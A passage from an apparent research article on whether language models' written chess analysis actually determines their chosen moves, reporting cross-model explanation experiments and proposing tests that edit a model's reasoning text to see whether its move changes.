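| Full explanation | 36%, 38%, 36% | 50%, 40%, 60% |

The masked explanations didn't reliably help Qwen find the correct move. Explanations from other puzzles lowered its accuracy, by 16 percentage points for brief explanations and 18 for calculations. Both drops are larger than chance would explain.

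Familiar chess vocabulary was a poor sign of good reasoning. In rook endings, the decoder recovered the chosen move more often from explanations that mentioned a typical theme than from those that didn't (52% vs. 40%), but the chosen move was correct less often (9% vs. 14%).

As Parfenova acknowledges, these experiments do not show whether GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning influenced its own move. They measure how one model responds to another model's explanation. The results also come from models that play chess poorly. A model that solves most puzzles after thousands of tokens of analysis may depend on its text much more than one that writes about a hundred words and usually picks the wrong move.

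### Editing the text to see whether the move changes

Researchers can test written reasoning in the same way that others tested the internal board, by changing it and observing the move. Suppose a model's text favors move A over move B because it claims that B loses a rook. An examiner can stop the model before it answers, alter the text, and let the same model continue from there. If the text determines the choice, the changes should have these effects:

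| Change to the text | Expected effect on the move |
|---|---|
| Delete the text and ask for a move at once | Move quality falls |
| Replace it with irrelevant text of the same length | Move quality falls about as much |
| Reword it but keep every line and judgement | The move stays the same |
| Change the claim that B loses a rook | The model switches to B |
| Change a remark that has no bearing on A or B | The move stays the same |

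Deleting the text is the simplest test, but it can't show whether the model benefited from the reasoning or just from the extra computation. Replacing it with irrelevant text controls for the computation, although Parfenova's results suggest that the replacement shouldn't be about chess, because analysis of another position can itself do harm. Changing the decisive claim is the strongest test, because a model that relies on the text should switch to a particular new move.

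The knight move that GPT-5 wrongly rejected in *ChessQA* would make a good test case. A researcher could correct the written reasoning to say that the knight blocks the line between the two queens, then see whether the model plays the move. This requires the complete reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Models with published weights allow this.

The edit should change a reason and leave the named move alone, because if the text already says "so the best move is B", a model that answers B may only be copying the last move it read. Explanations that announce the move first have the same problem, since analysis written afterward can't have influenced the announcement. A shortened example from QUEEN names a pawn promotion as the best move and then gives the line that follows. To test such a model, the examiner would have to look at what it wrote before it first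 named the move, or have it write its analysis first.

An unchanged move is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the text or used it and corrected it. If the examiner inserts a false claim that B wins a queen, a capable model may check the claim against the position, find the error and still play A. The text it writes next may show the correction. If it doesn't, the examiner can choose positions where both A and B are reasonable and change only the judgement between them, so that the board doesn't reveal the edit.
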